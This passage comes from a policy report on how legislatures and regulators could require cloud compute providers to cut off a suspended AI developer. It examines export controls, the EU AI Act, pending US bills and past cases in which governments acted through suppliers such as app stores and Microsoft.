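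The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), the part of Commerce that administers these controls, explained why when a company asked whether they covered cloud services. It reasoned that a provider of computing capacity performs a service and does not ship or transmit any item to the user. If the user downloads controlled data that the computers produced, the provider is not the exporter, because the user gets the main benefit. The bureau concluded that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

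Two more opinions followed. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the one from 2011 dealt with a provider's own foreign technicians. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export." Under the opinion, the provider did not need deemed export licenses for foreign staff who could see its customers' data, because it was not the exporter of that data.

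The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), addressed software that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, because the user sends data in and gets processed data back while the software stays on the server. The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of Photoshop, which a foreign user can operate through a server much like a copy installed at home. The distinction between using software remotely and exporting it makes legal sense if the purpose is to keep track of copies. It makes much less sense for AI chips, because a company that wants to train a model needs the calculations and doesn't particularly need to own the hardware.

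The 2009 opinion left some restrictions in place. An American company needs a license to perform any service that it knows will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, or missiles in certain countries. A company counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that the service will assist them. The bureau also warned that a provider might need the Treasury's permission to serve certain countries or persons.

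The weapons restriction applies to what the cloud company does, whether or not an item moves. But a provider that hosts a general chatbot does not know that it is helping with any particular weapon, even if the chatbot could help someone build one. In its June 2026 letter to the developer, Anthropic, Commerce relied on related controls covering military-intelligence uses.

After October 2022, these opinions let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China was remotely using the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%.

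### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would settle the argument by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes Commerce's controls. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. It would let Commerce license remote access as it does exports. Remote access would mean a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would still have to write regulations saying which items, users and purposes needed a license.

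An American developer is not a foreign person, so the bill would not let Commerce cut off its cloud accounts. But many of the developer's engineers may be foreign nationals, and the House text, read literally, could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco who uses a cluster in Texas. Commerce might then require a license for those engineers to use the machines the developer rents. That would be disruptive, but the American staff could continue working.

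The Senate's version is narrower. It covers only "foreign persons of concern", meaning the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, companies located or headquartered in those countries, and people under their jurisdiction. It also covers only IaaS. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms, because a company shut out of IaaS could train its model on a managed platform instead.

The House text also appears to include finished software. IAPS points out that this could let Commerce control foreign access to American AI models, which would hurt the developer's sales abroad but would not affect its computing power.

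An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 and stalled in the Senate. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on July 30 that the Senate had still not voted, and suggested that Congress might attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act. As of December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls in that act, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). It was unclear whether those controls would cover remote access.

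### The rule of November 19, 2026

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricts remote computing by controlling the chips. Commerce issued it without waiting for Congress, and it took effect on the day it was published. Under its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, reexports them, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

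"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. Commerce introduced this measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to compare chips that calculate with different levels of precision:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions) × (length of each number in bits)

The factor of two counts each multiply-and-add as two arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-adds. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the TPP hardly changes. A data center would reach the threshold of 12,000,000 with about 760 H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 of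 them would be enough.

This threshold is low for frontier AI. On the assumptions used earlier, 760 H100s would take more than 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is also easy to check, since it depends on the number and type of chips and not on how the customer uses them.

A provider can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the total is counted across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Norwegian company operates two data centers, and a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in one and 400 in the other. Neither site crosses the threshold alone, but if they count as linked, the total is 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP.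 Anyone who knows this and ships more controlled chips to either site then needs a license, apparently even if the chips are meant for other tenants. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve China-linked customers from the rest.

The knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction, so a chip seller that knows nothing about the data center's customers when it ships does not need a license under this provision. Ignoring warning signs is no defense, however, if awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Commerce expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. It made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

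Chips that are already abroad are the harder case. If a data center later starts providing compute above the threshold to a China-linked company, the rule requires a license for that change of use, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Data centers that were already providing such services before the rule was published have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words, so the explicit threat is to their supply of new chips.

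The bureau had been more lenient six months earlier. In guidance issued on May 31, it confirmed that exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. But as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) noted in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, it added that data center operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had if they were "bona fide", a term it did not define.

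The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the old opinions about cloud computing without entirely overturning them. Commerce can still accept that renting out a computer is a service, because the license requirement applies to the chips inside. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, had said that the bureau had "no authority" to require a license for this kind of access. The new rule is easiest to defend for chips that have not left the seller, and harder to defend for chips that have sat in the same building for two years while only the customer changed. Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers contestable.

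For a Chinese company, the practical effect may come close to a provider order, because a data center has to choose between that customer and its future chips, or ask Commerce for permission. An order to suspend an American developer would differ from it in several ways:

- The rule applies to a class of customers, which it defines by the location of a headquarters. Commerce does not name a company and tell providers to drop it.
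- Commerce can approve the service. It reviews applications case by case, while a suspension would leave the provider no choice.
- The rule depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer abroad. A chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Texas involves none of these, so the rule does not reach the machines on which an American developer is most likely to train.

Commerce might be able to restrict part of an American developer's computing abroad by attaching conditions to chip licenses. It has already used such a condition against Chinese users. Its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ties licenses for certain chip sales to know-your-customer checks against unauthorized remote access. In principle, a future license could forbid an overseas data center from serving a suspended American company. But the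 November rule generally favors American companies. It requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for US-headquartered companies there if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

### What the EU can order

European law deals more directly with AI models and less with the computers that run them. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act defines a provider as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that only rents out the machines is not a provider, so Article 93 supports only orders to developers.

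Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Unlike the American powers over foreign customers, Article 93 applies equally to a French developer and a Californian one that offers its model in Europe. Its strongest measures govern whether the model can be on the European market, and may not stop the developer from training the next one, especially in another country.

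The EU's general law on product safety, Regulation 2019/1020, does apply to other companies. It gives national market surveillance authorities their powers, and the AI Act applies it to AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model. Article 14(4)(k) covers cases where no other effective means can eliminate a serious risk. It refers to an "online interface", which is a website, app or other software through which a company gives users access to its products. An authority can require the removal of content about the product from the interface, or a warning to people who visit it. If nobody complies, the authority can require internet service companies to restrict access to the interface, and it can ask other companies to do so.

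A cloud company could well count as an internet service company for this purpose, since the EU's definition includes businesses that host websites. An authority could then perhaps order Amazon or Microsoft to block a chatbot's website for European users, if the developer had ignored an earlier demand. It is less certain that the power covers the programming interface that other businesses use to send requests to the model. It does not extend to the computers behind the interface, so the cloud company could comply by blocking a web address while the developer kept training its next model on thousands of accelerators in the same data center.

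## What a law requiring providers to cut off a developer would need to say

Existing powers are poorly suited to domestic developers, so Congress or a state would probably have to pass a new law before a regulator could enforce a suspension through cloud providers. The law could forbid providers to supply large amounts of compute to unlicensed customers, require them to cut off a particular developer when the regulator orders it, or require them to look for violations themselves and stop the ones they find.

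| Duty | What the provider has to know | What it has to decide | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a license | Who the customer is, how much it rents, whether its license is valid | Whether the customer is large enough to need one | Every large customer |
| Obey an order | Which accounts belong to the named developer | Very little | The suppliers of one developer, on rare occasions |
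| Detect violations | What the customer's machines are calculating and what its license allows | Whether there is a violation and what to do about it | Every large customer, all the time |

An order requires the least of the provider, because the regulator has already decided that the developer must stop. The provider only has to find the developer's accounts and close them, though it may lose a very large customer.

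A license check is more work, but it works even if the regulator does not know who supplies the developer. The regulator could keep a public register of licensed developers and remove a developer when it suspends the license. Every provider would then have to refuse that developer, including any provider the developer first approaches after the suspension. The statute would need to apply the check to existing rentals as well as new ones. Otherwise a developer with a five-year contract could keep using its rented machines after losing its license.

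Detecting violations is by far the most demanding duty the law could give providers. For example, a license might require a developer to test whether a new model can help someone make biological weapons before its staff use it, and a provider cannot tell from power readings whether anyone ran the test. If the law also punished providers for violations they missed, their safest course would be to drop any customer whose work looked unusual. Requiring providers to report suspicions to the regulator would bring much of the benefit and let the regulator decide whether to act.

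### Should providers decide who gets compute?

Sastry and colleagues thought that providers should not decide this, because they profit from granting access. A provider that would lose a customer worth billions of dollars by stopping a violation has a reason to interpret the evidence in the customer's favor. A provider can also have an incentive to find a violation, if it sells competing models or has invested in one of the customer's rivals.

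Another objection, which applies even when the government makes the decision, is that infrastructure companies should serve every lawful customer on the same terms, as telephone companies do, and leave the customer's conduct to the police and the courts. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, expressed a similar worry in 2017, when he told his staff, just after dropping a neo-Nazi website, that nobody should have that power. Infrastructure companies also have crude tools, which tend to stop everything a customer does. And once providers have built a system for shutting down dangerous AI developers, a government could use it against customers it merely dislikes.

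The neutrality objection seems very strong against a duty to detect violations and much weaker against a duty to obey orders. A bank that freezes an account because a court ordered it to has not taken sides. A legislature can also require neutrality in general and make an exception for orders. The July 3 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (S.B. 1047, 2024) came close to this. It would have required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources, to publish uniform prices, and not to discriminate unlawfully over price or access. The final text kept the shutdown duty and dropped the one on pricing and access. Neither version addresses the worry about future misuse. That worry depends on how narrowly a statute defines the grounds for an order.

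### Why 10²⁶ operations is a poor trigger

To require a license check for large-scale compute, the law would need to define "large-scale." Several American proposals have used 10²⁶ training operations, but that threshold no longer separates frontier models from the rest. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A provider that asked for a license only above 10²⁶ could have hosted the training of most of those models without asking for one.

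In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more computing power. The trigger might therefore still catch the largest models. Counting the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training would not bring in the others, because Anthropic's figures already include it, according to the same thread.

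Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. On the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day run of that size needs about 3,800 H100s, compared with 38,000 for a 10²⁶ run, so the lower threshold would require providers to check many more customers.

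Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, worries instead that more and more models will pass any fixed threshold as training budgets grow, so a regulator must either handle a large number of them or keep raising the threshold. Both problems can occur at once, with ordinary models rising above the threshold while dangerous ones, trained more efficiently, stay below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends updating such thresholds, combining them with other measures, and using them to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

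Current bills handle this in different ways:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its text of July 22, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator may raise that number but not lower it. The threshold also limits the bill's emergency orders, so the government could not use one against a dangerous model below the line, even if it knew exactly who had built it.
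- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose development used more than $100 million of compute at market prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 50 million hours on an H100, or about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 34% utilization. As chips improve, the same money buys more computation and the threshold drifts upward. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definition every year and could correct for this.
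- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act looks at what a model can do. As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains, it would cover models that perform well on tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety, or that someone could modify to do so.

Warner's definition is closer to what a regulator cares about, but a provider could never apply it, because it does not know what its customers' models can do. The provider's license check should instead depend on how many chips a customer rents and for how long, while the regulator should judge which models are dangerous and name their developers in orders. The law would need to specify a period, because even 1,000 H100s are enough to train a covered model if a customer is willing to wait nine years. S.B. 1047 would have applied its checks to customers using enough compute "to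 train a covered model", without specifying a period.

### What three bills would require of providers

S.B. 1047 came closest to creating the kind of provider duty a suspension needs. The final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required anyone operating a large computing cluster to adopt written policies for very large customers. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would also have had to repeat these checks before each further use on that scale and keep the internet addresses from which customers logged in.

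The last item on the list would have required providers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or operate the customer's models. But the bill didn't specify who could order a provider to do this, or how. California's attorney general could have sued for an injunction after a violation, but that is different from a regulator ordering a shutdown.

The definition of a cluster also set a surprisingly high threshold, a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many using 8-bit. The 38,000-chip run described earlier would fit in a smaller cluster. A provider that kept such a cluster separate from its other machines could arguably have hosted a 10²⁶ run without having any of these duties.

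The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, applies to AI companies, not to their landlords or cloud suppliers. It covers a company only if the company operates the AI technology, makes it available to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earns at least $500 million a year from it, so a company that only rents out machines is not covered. Amazon might be covered for a model that it runs and sells through Bedrock, if it earned enough from that model. The bill's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), also describes duties on developers.

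The Secretary could try to add cloud companies when updating the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered company. That could be challenged, because the Act's duties are written for a company that can stop its own model and notify its own users. The duties also mostly concern inference and user access. The bill lists slowing a model's "compute allocation" as a possible measure, but the AI company would be the one to do it. The bill does not expressly mention stopping a training run.

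The July text of the FRONTIER Act is more ambiguous. It never mentions compute providers, but an emergency order would bind anyone who has actual notice of it and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer in the suspended activity. The phrase comes from the federal rule on injunctions, so courts would presumably face the same disagreement that exists between the Cloudflare case and the one about defamatory posts. A provider that knowingly kept running a suspended training job would probably violate the order.

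The government would serve the order on the developer, and the provider would be bound as soon as it learned of the order, perhaps from a newspaper. The provider would face the same penalties as the developer but could not apply for a hearing or ask the government to withdraw the order, because the bill gives those rights only to the developer.

The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way the federal government could restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the president used the Defense Production Act to take away a developer's accelerators for that reason, the action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue. To allow orders requiring providers to cut off a developer, Congress would therefore have to include them in this bill or write an exception to it.

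| Clause | S.B. 1047, final text | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that only rent out compute | Bound, if they operate a large enough cluster | Not bound | Perhaps bound, if they knowingly help |
| Deadline for stopping | None, only a capability to stop "promptly" | "As soon as practicable" for the accompanying duties | Set in each order |
| Preservation | Operators' records of their compliance, for seven years | Model weights and telemetry | No special duty in an emergency order |
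| Immunity for suppliers that obey | None | None | None |
| End of an order | No order procedure | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable |
| Maximum fine | $50,000, then $100,000, with a $10 million cap for cluster operators | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

All three would need additions before they could be used to order providers to cut off a developer. The rest of this section describes those additions.

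### Getting the right order to the right company

The statute should name the kinds of company it binds. These should include cloud companies, specialist AI clouds, resellers, and services that sell ready-made models. It should usually leave out data center landlords, since cutting the power to a data hall may affect other customers. If it does include them, it should require the regulator to show that no company closer to the developer can cut off its computing power.

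Each order should identify the developer, its known subsidiaries and the activity that has to stop. The FRONTIER Act is a good template, since its orders must describe the restriction and the conduct that created the risk, and can be limited to part of the developer's work. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. That default makes sense for a developer, which knows where its models came from. An order addressed to a provider should instead specify accounts or clusters, because the provider doesn't know the models' origins.

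The provider also has to know that the order is real. In 2021, hackers got customer data from Apple and Meta by forging emergency requests from the police. A forged shutdown order could do far more damage, and a competitor or a foreign government would have a motive to send one. The statute could require a digital signature from the regulator, delivery to a contact registered in advance, and confirmation through a separate channel. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers register three points of contact with the government, and extending that duty to their compute providers would cost very little.

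These checks should take minutes if everyone has exchanged keys and telephone numbers beforehand. A provider that cannot confirm an order in that time could still take steps that are easy to undo, such as refusing the developer new capacity.

### Deadlines and dependent users

The law would need to set separate deadlines for stopping training runs and for shutting down services that customers use. Terms such as "promptly" and "as soon as practicable" leave the provider to guess how quickly to act. A single deadline for everything would be almost as bad, because some parts of a shutdown do much more harm than others. Outside customers don't depend on a training run from minute to minute, but a chatbot may be part of a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks.

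A statute could reasonably give a provider, for example, an hour to block new rentals and large outbound transfers, several hours to stop training, and a few days to wind down public inference. The regulator would need the power to shorten these deadlines if the danger came from public use of the model, as it would if the model were helping people attack computer networks.

Both older and newer bills include provisions for users who depend on a model. S.B. 1047 would have required developers, but not cluster operators, to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider this risk and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Lieu has criticized the June order against Anthropic as a "blunt trade instrument" that offered no graduated options.

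Graduated measures usually need the developer's help, because the developer knows which customers are hospitals and can send them to an older model, which the provider usually cannot do. A statute could let the developer keep operating a small cluster for approved users during the wind-down and require the provider to shut down the rest. If the developer refuses to cooperate, or the regulator cannot trust it to run even that cluster, the remaining options are to leave the service running or cut everyone off.

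### Keeping the files

An order should forbid the provider from deleting the developer's weights, checkpoints, data and usage records. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the AI company to preserve weights and telemetry (the technical readings its systems produce). An order to a provider needs the same clause for the copies on rented machines.

Storage is cheap compared with training. At about 2 cents per gigabyte per month, a two-terabyte model costs $40 a month to store, and ten petabytes of training data and checkpoints would cost about $200,000 a month. The statute would need to say whether the developer or the government pays, since a provider might otherwise delete the files for nonpayment.

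An order to preserve files should not authorize anyone to read them. To inspect the weights, a government should need whatever warrant or separate power the law requires. The statute should also set a date after which the provider may return or delete the files, so that a forgotten order does not keep the developer's most valuable property from it indefinitely.

### Contracts and immunity

Under a large compute contract, the provider may have to supply a certain amount of capacity, give notice before termination, and pay if the machines are unavailable. A developer could therefore sue a provider for obeying a cutoff order. The statute should say that complying with the order is not a breach of contract and that the order overrides any conflicting terms.

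Another of Warner's bills, the Data Center Act, would make data centers using 25 megawatts or more disclose their electricity and water use. According to King & Spalding, the bill would void confidentiality clauses that restrict disclosure, make conflicting clauses unenforceable and preempt contrary state contract law. It would not require providers to cut off customers, but a law that did could override contracts in the same way. The override should extend only as far as the regulator's order requires. If the order stops a training run, the provider should not be able to use it to get out of an inference contract that has become unprofitable.

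Immunity protects the provider from other claims, such as those of a business that relied on the suspended chatbot. Without it, a provider would take longer to obey or ask a court for permission first. But immunity that is too broad removes the provider's reason to be careful. If a provider closes the wrong startup's account, an order against another developer should not protect it from liability.

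The immunity in the FRONTIER Act would be too broad for providers. The Act licenses independent organizations to assess developers, and protects those organizations from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The only exception is for willful misconduct causing death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If providers had the same protection, a startup that lost its business because of a careless cut-off would get no compensation. A better clause would protect a provider that checked the order and took reasonable care to identify the accounts. If the order was unlawful, the government could compensate the developer, which would also give officials a reason to be careful.

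### How large should the penalty be?

The maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, sounds enormous. Whether it would move a compute provider depends on the contract. The bill would not apply to a company that only rents out compute, but the figure is useful for comparison:

- OpenAI's agreement with Amazon Web Services, announced in November 2025, was worth $38 billion over seven years. That is about $15 million a day, so the fine would exceed the revenue.
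- OpenAI's reported 2025 agreement with Oracle was worth $300 billion over about five years. That is about $164 million a day, or eight times the fine.

In the second case, a provider that ignored the order could pay the fine every day and keep $144 million in revenue. Leaving aside electricity and other running costs, obeying would be cheaper only if the provider could rent nearly nine-tenths of the capacity to other customers at the same price. These figures are averages over the whole contract, and actual spending would start lower and grow. Large public companies also have reasons besides the fine to obey the law.

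The clause about contracts changes the provider's incentive to comply. If the developer has to keep paying for its reserved machines during a suspension, the provider loses almost nothing by turning them off. If payments stop, the provider bears much of the cost of a violation it did not commit. Making the developer pay would therefore improve compliance more than a moderate increase in the fine would, but it would be harsh on a developer that later proved the suspension was a mistake. The statute could require the government to reimburse the developer in that case.

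S.B. 1047's final penalties for cluster operators were small compared with the rent they collect. A customer renting 38,000 H100s at $2 an hour each pays $76,000 an hour, so the $50,000 fine for a first violation equals about 40 minutes of rent. The California Legislature's July 2024 draft appears to have exposed operators to a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used for training, or up to $16.5 million for a run costing $165 million.

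A fine based on revenue would work better than a fixed amount. If the maximum were twice what the provider earned from the developer on each day of the violation, a provider that ignored an order would lose money under either of the OpenAI contracts. Criminal penalties may matter more to the people deciding whether to comply. The FRONTIER Act provides for up to ten years in prison for willful violations.

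A provider that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars for overlooking one of the developer's subsidiaries would close every account that looked remotely connected to the developer. The heaviest fines should therefore apply only to providers that knowingly keep serving the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act already excuses trivial violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days. A law on provider orders could similarly excuse a provider for missing an account after a reasonable search, if it closes the account as soon as it learns whose it is.

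### Ending the suspension

A suspension needs an end date; otherwise it continues until somebody in government acts. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the government could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. The developer could apply at any time for the order to end, and the government would have to answer within 14 days. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for its orders. A company gets 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. If the Secretary does not answer a request within five days, it counts as refused.

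A provider's duty to withhold service should end on the date stated in the order unless the provider receives an authenticated renewal. An early withdrawal should go through the same secure channel as the original order, since a suspended developer would have a strong motive to forge a withdrawal. Providers should also have a right to their own hearing, at least about whether an account belongs to the developer and whether they can carry out the order without cutting off other customers.

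A developer that gets its license back may have nowhere to train unless the statute requires the provider to hold its machines during the suspension. A provider with 38,000 idle accelerators will want to rent them to someone else, and the next customer may sign for a year. But keeping them idle for 90 days would cost about $165 million, as much as the training run in the earlier example, and someone would have to pay for it. One compromise would let the provider rent the machines out for short periods during the suspension and give the developer first claim on them when the order ends.

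## Cases in which governments moved against a company through its suppliers

No country is known to have passed a law like this for AI developers. Governments have, however, acted against other kinds of companies through their suppliers, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried something similar against Anthropic. None of these cases involved halting a training run, but they show how cloud companies, app stores and contractors behave when a government tells them, or seems to tell them, to drop a customer.

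| Case | Suppliers or partners under pressure | Legal basis | How quickly service stopped | What kept working | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2025 | App stores and hosting companies | A federal statute of 2024 | At the deadline, after 270 days' notice | Very little for 14 hours, then almost everything | The government did not enforce the law, and ByteDance gave up control of the US business |
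| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within ten days of the sanctions | The refinery, at a reduced rate | Microsoft restored service |
| Piracy Shield, since 2024 | Internet providers and Cloudflare | An Italian law of 2023 | Within 30 minutes, if the company complies | Cloudflare's address service | Cloudflare appealed a €14.2 million fine |
| UK Online Safety Act | Payment, search, advertising and other services | Sections 144 to 148 of the Act | No order publicly known | Everything | The regulator said in May 2026 that it was preparing an application |
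| Anthropic, 2026 | Defense contractors | A social media post, then two procurement laws | 180 days allowed for removal | Claude outside defense work | Conflicting rulings, with a rehearing request pending |

### TikTok's app stores and hosts

After courts blocked the 2020 attempt to bar American companies from hosting TikTok, Congress authorized such a ban in the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, signed in April 2024. The Act gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, 270 days to sell the app. If it did not sell in that time, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support it for American users. The Act defines hosting as providing "storage and computing resources" for a website or online service, which is close to what a compute provider does.

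Suppliers faced much heavier penalties than TikTok did. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), an app store or host that kept supporting a banned app could owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated it. The app's owner risked up to $500 per affected user, and only for failing to give users their data. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum penalty for a supplier was around $850 billion, roughly 15 times the annual revenue of Oracle, which hosted TikTok's American data.

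The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. The Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who was about to take office. TikTok replied that its suppliers needed a firmer promise, and shut down for American users late on January 18. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores.

The shutdown lasted about 14 hours. On January 19 Trump promised that companies helping TikTok stay online would face no liability, and TikTok came back with its hosts' agreement. Apple and Google did not return the app to their stores until February 13, after receiving letters from the attorney general. In the meantime, people who already had the app could use it but not update it.

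On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. In letters that became public in July 2025, the attorney general told Apple, Google, Oracle, the data center landlord Digital Realty and others that they had not broken the law and that the department was giving up any claims against them. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of less than 20%.

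The threat to suppliers clearly worked for a night. But TikTok turned off its own service, so the episode is little evidence of whether a host could shut down a customer that refused to stop. The machines must also have stayed intact, since the service returned so quickly. A frontier developer with 270 days' notice would have plenty of time to finish its training run or sign contracts with providers abroad.

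The penalty formula would also fail during training, because a model still in training has no users and a fine of $5,000 per user would be zero. A fine based on the provider's revenue from the developer would not have this problem.

### Microsoft and an Indian oil refiner

On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data and to software it had fully paid for, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

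Nobody appears to have ordered Microsoft to suspend Nayara's services. EU sanctions bind European companies and business done in Europe. Microsoft is American, Nayara is Indian, and Nayara bought the services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. But Microsoft has large European operations, and its lawyers may have worried that these helped deliver the services. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

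Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on July 28. Microsoft restored all services just before the hearing, as Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reported on July 30. The outage may have lasted only two days. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* says Microsoft stopped service "on Monday", and July 28 was a Monday, but the suspension could have begun the week before.

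WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) describes the result as a ruling for Nayara. Since Microsoft had already backed down, the court probably did not have to decide whether European sanctions justified the suspension. Microsoft backed down because of pressure in India, while the sanctions that had prompted the suspension remained in force and unchanged.

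The refinery kept running throughout. It reduced its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. An oil company can move its email elsewhere and keep refining, but a frontier developer that loses its accelerators loses the equipment that makes its product. A cut-off of the same length would therefore do the developer more harm and give it a stronger reason to go to court on the first day.

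An American suspension order could lead to the same conflict abroad. If an American cloud company's Indian subsidiary rented machines in India to a suspended developer, an Indian court might order the subsidiary to honor the contract.

### Italy's 30-minute rule

Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in February 2024, is meant to stop illegal streams of live sports. Rights holders report an internet address through an online platform, and internet companies have 30 minutes to block it. No judge reviews the address first. By January 2026 the system had disabled more than 65,000 domain names and about 14,000 IP addresses, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*.

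Some of the blocks hit innocent websites. In February 2024 the system blocked a Cloudflare address shared by many unrelated sites, and all of them became unreachable for many Italian users. In October 2024 somebody reported an address used by Google Drive, and people across Italy could not download their own files for several hours. TorrentFreak's *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* mentions multiple reports of such overblocking.

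Cloudflare refused to take part. Besides protecting websites, it runs a free service called 1.1.1.1, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. The Italian regulator, AGCOM, complained that people used this service to get around the blocks. In February 2025, AGCOM ordered Cloudflare to block over 15,000 domains and IP addresses, according to heise online's *Cloudflare record fine*. Cloudflare replied that filtering a global service would be "impossible" without slowing it down for everyone.

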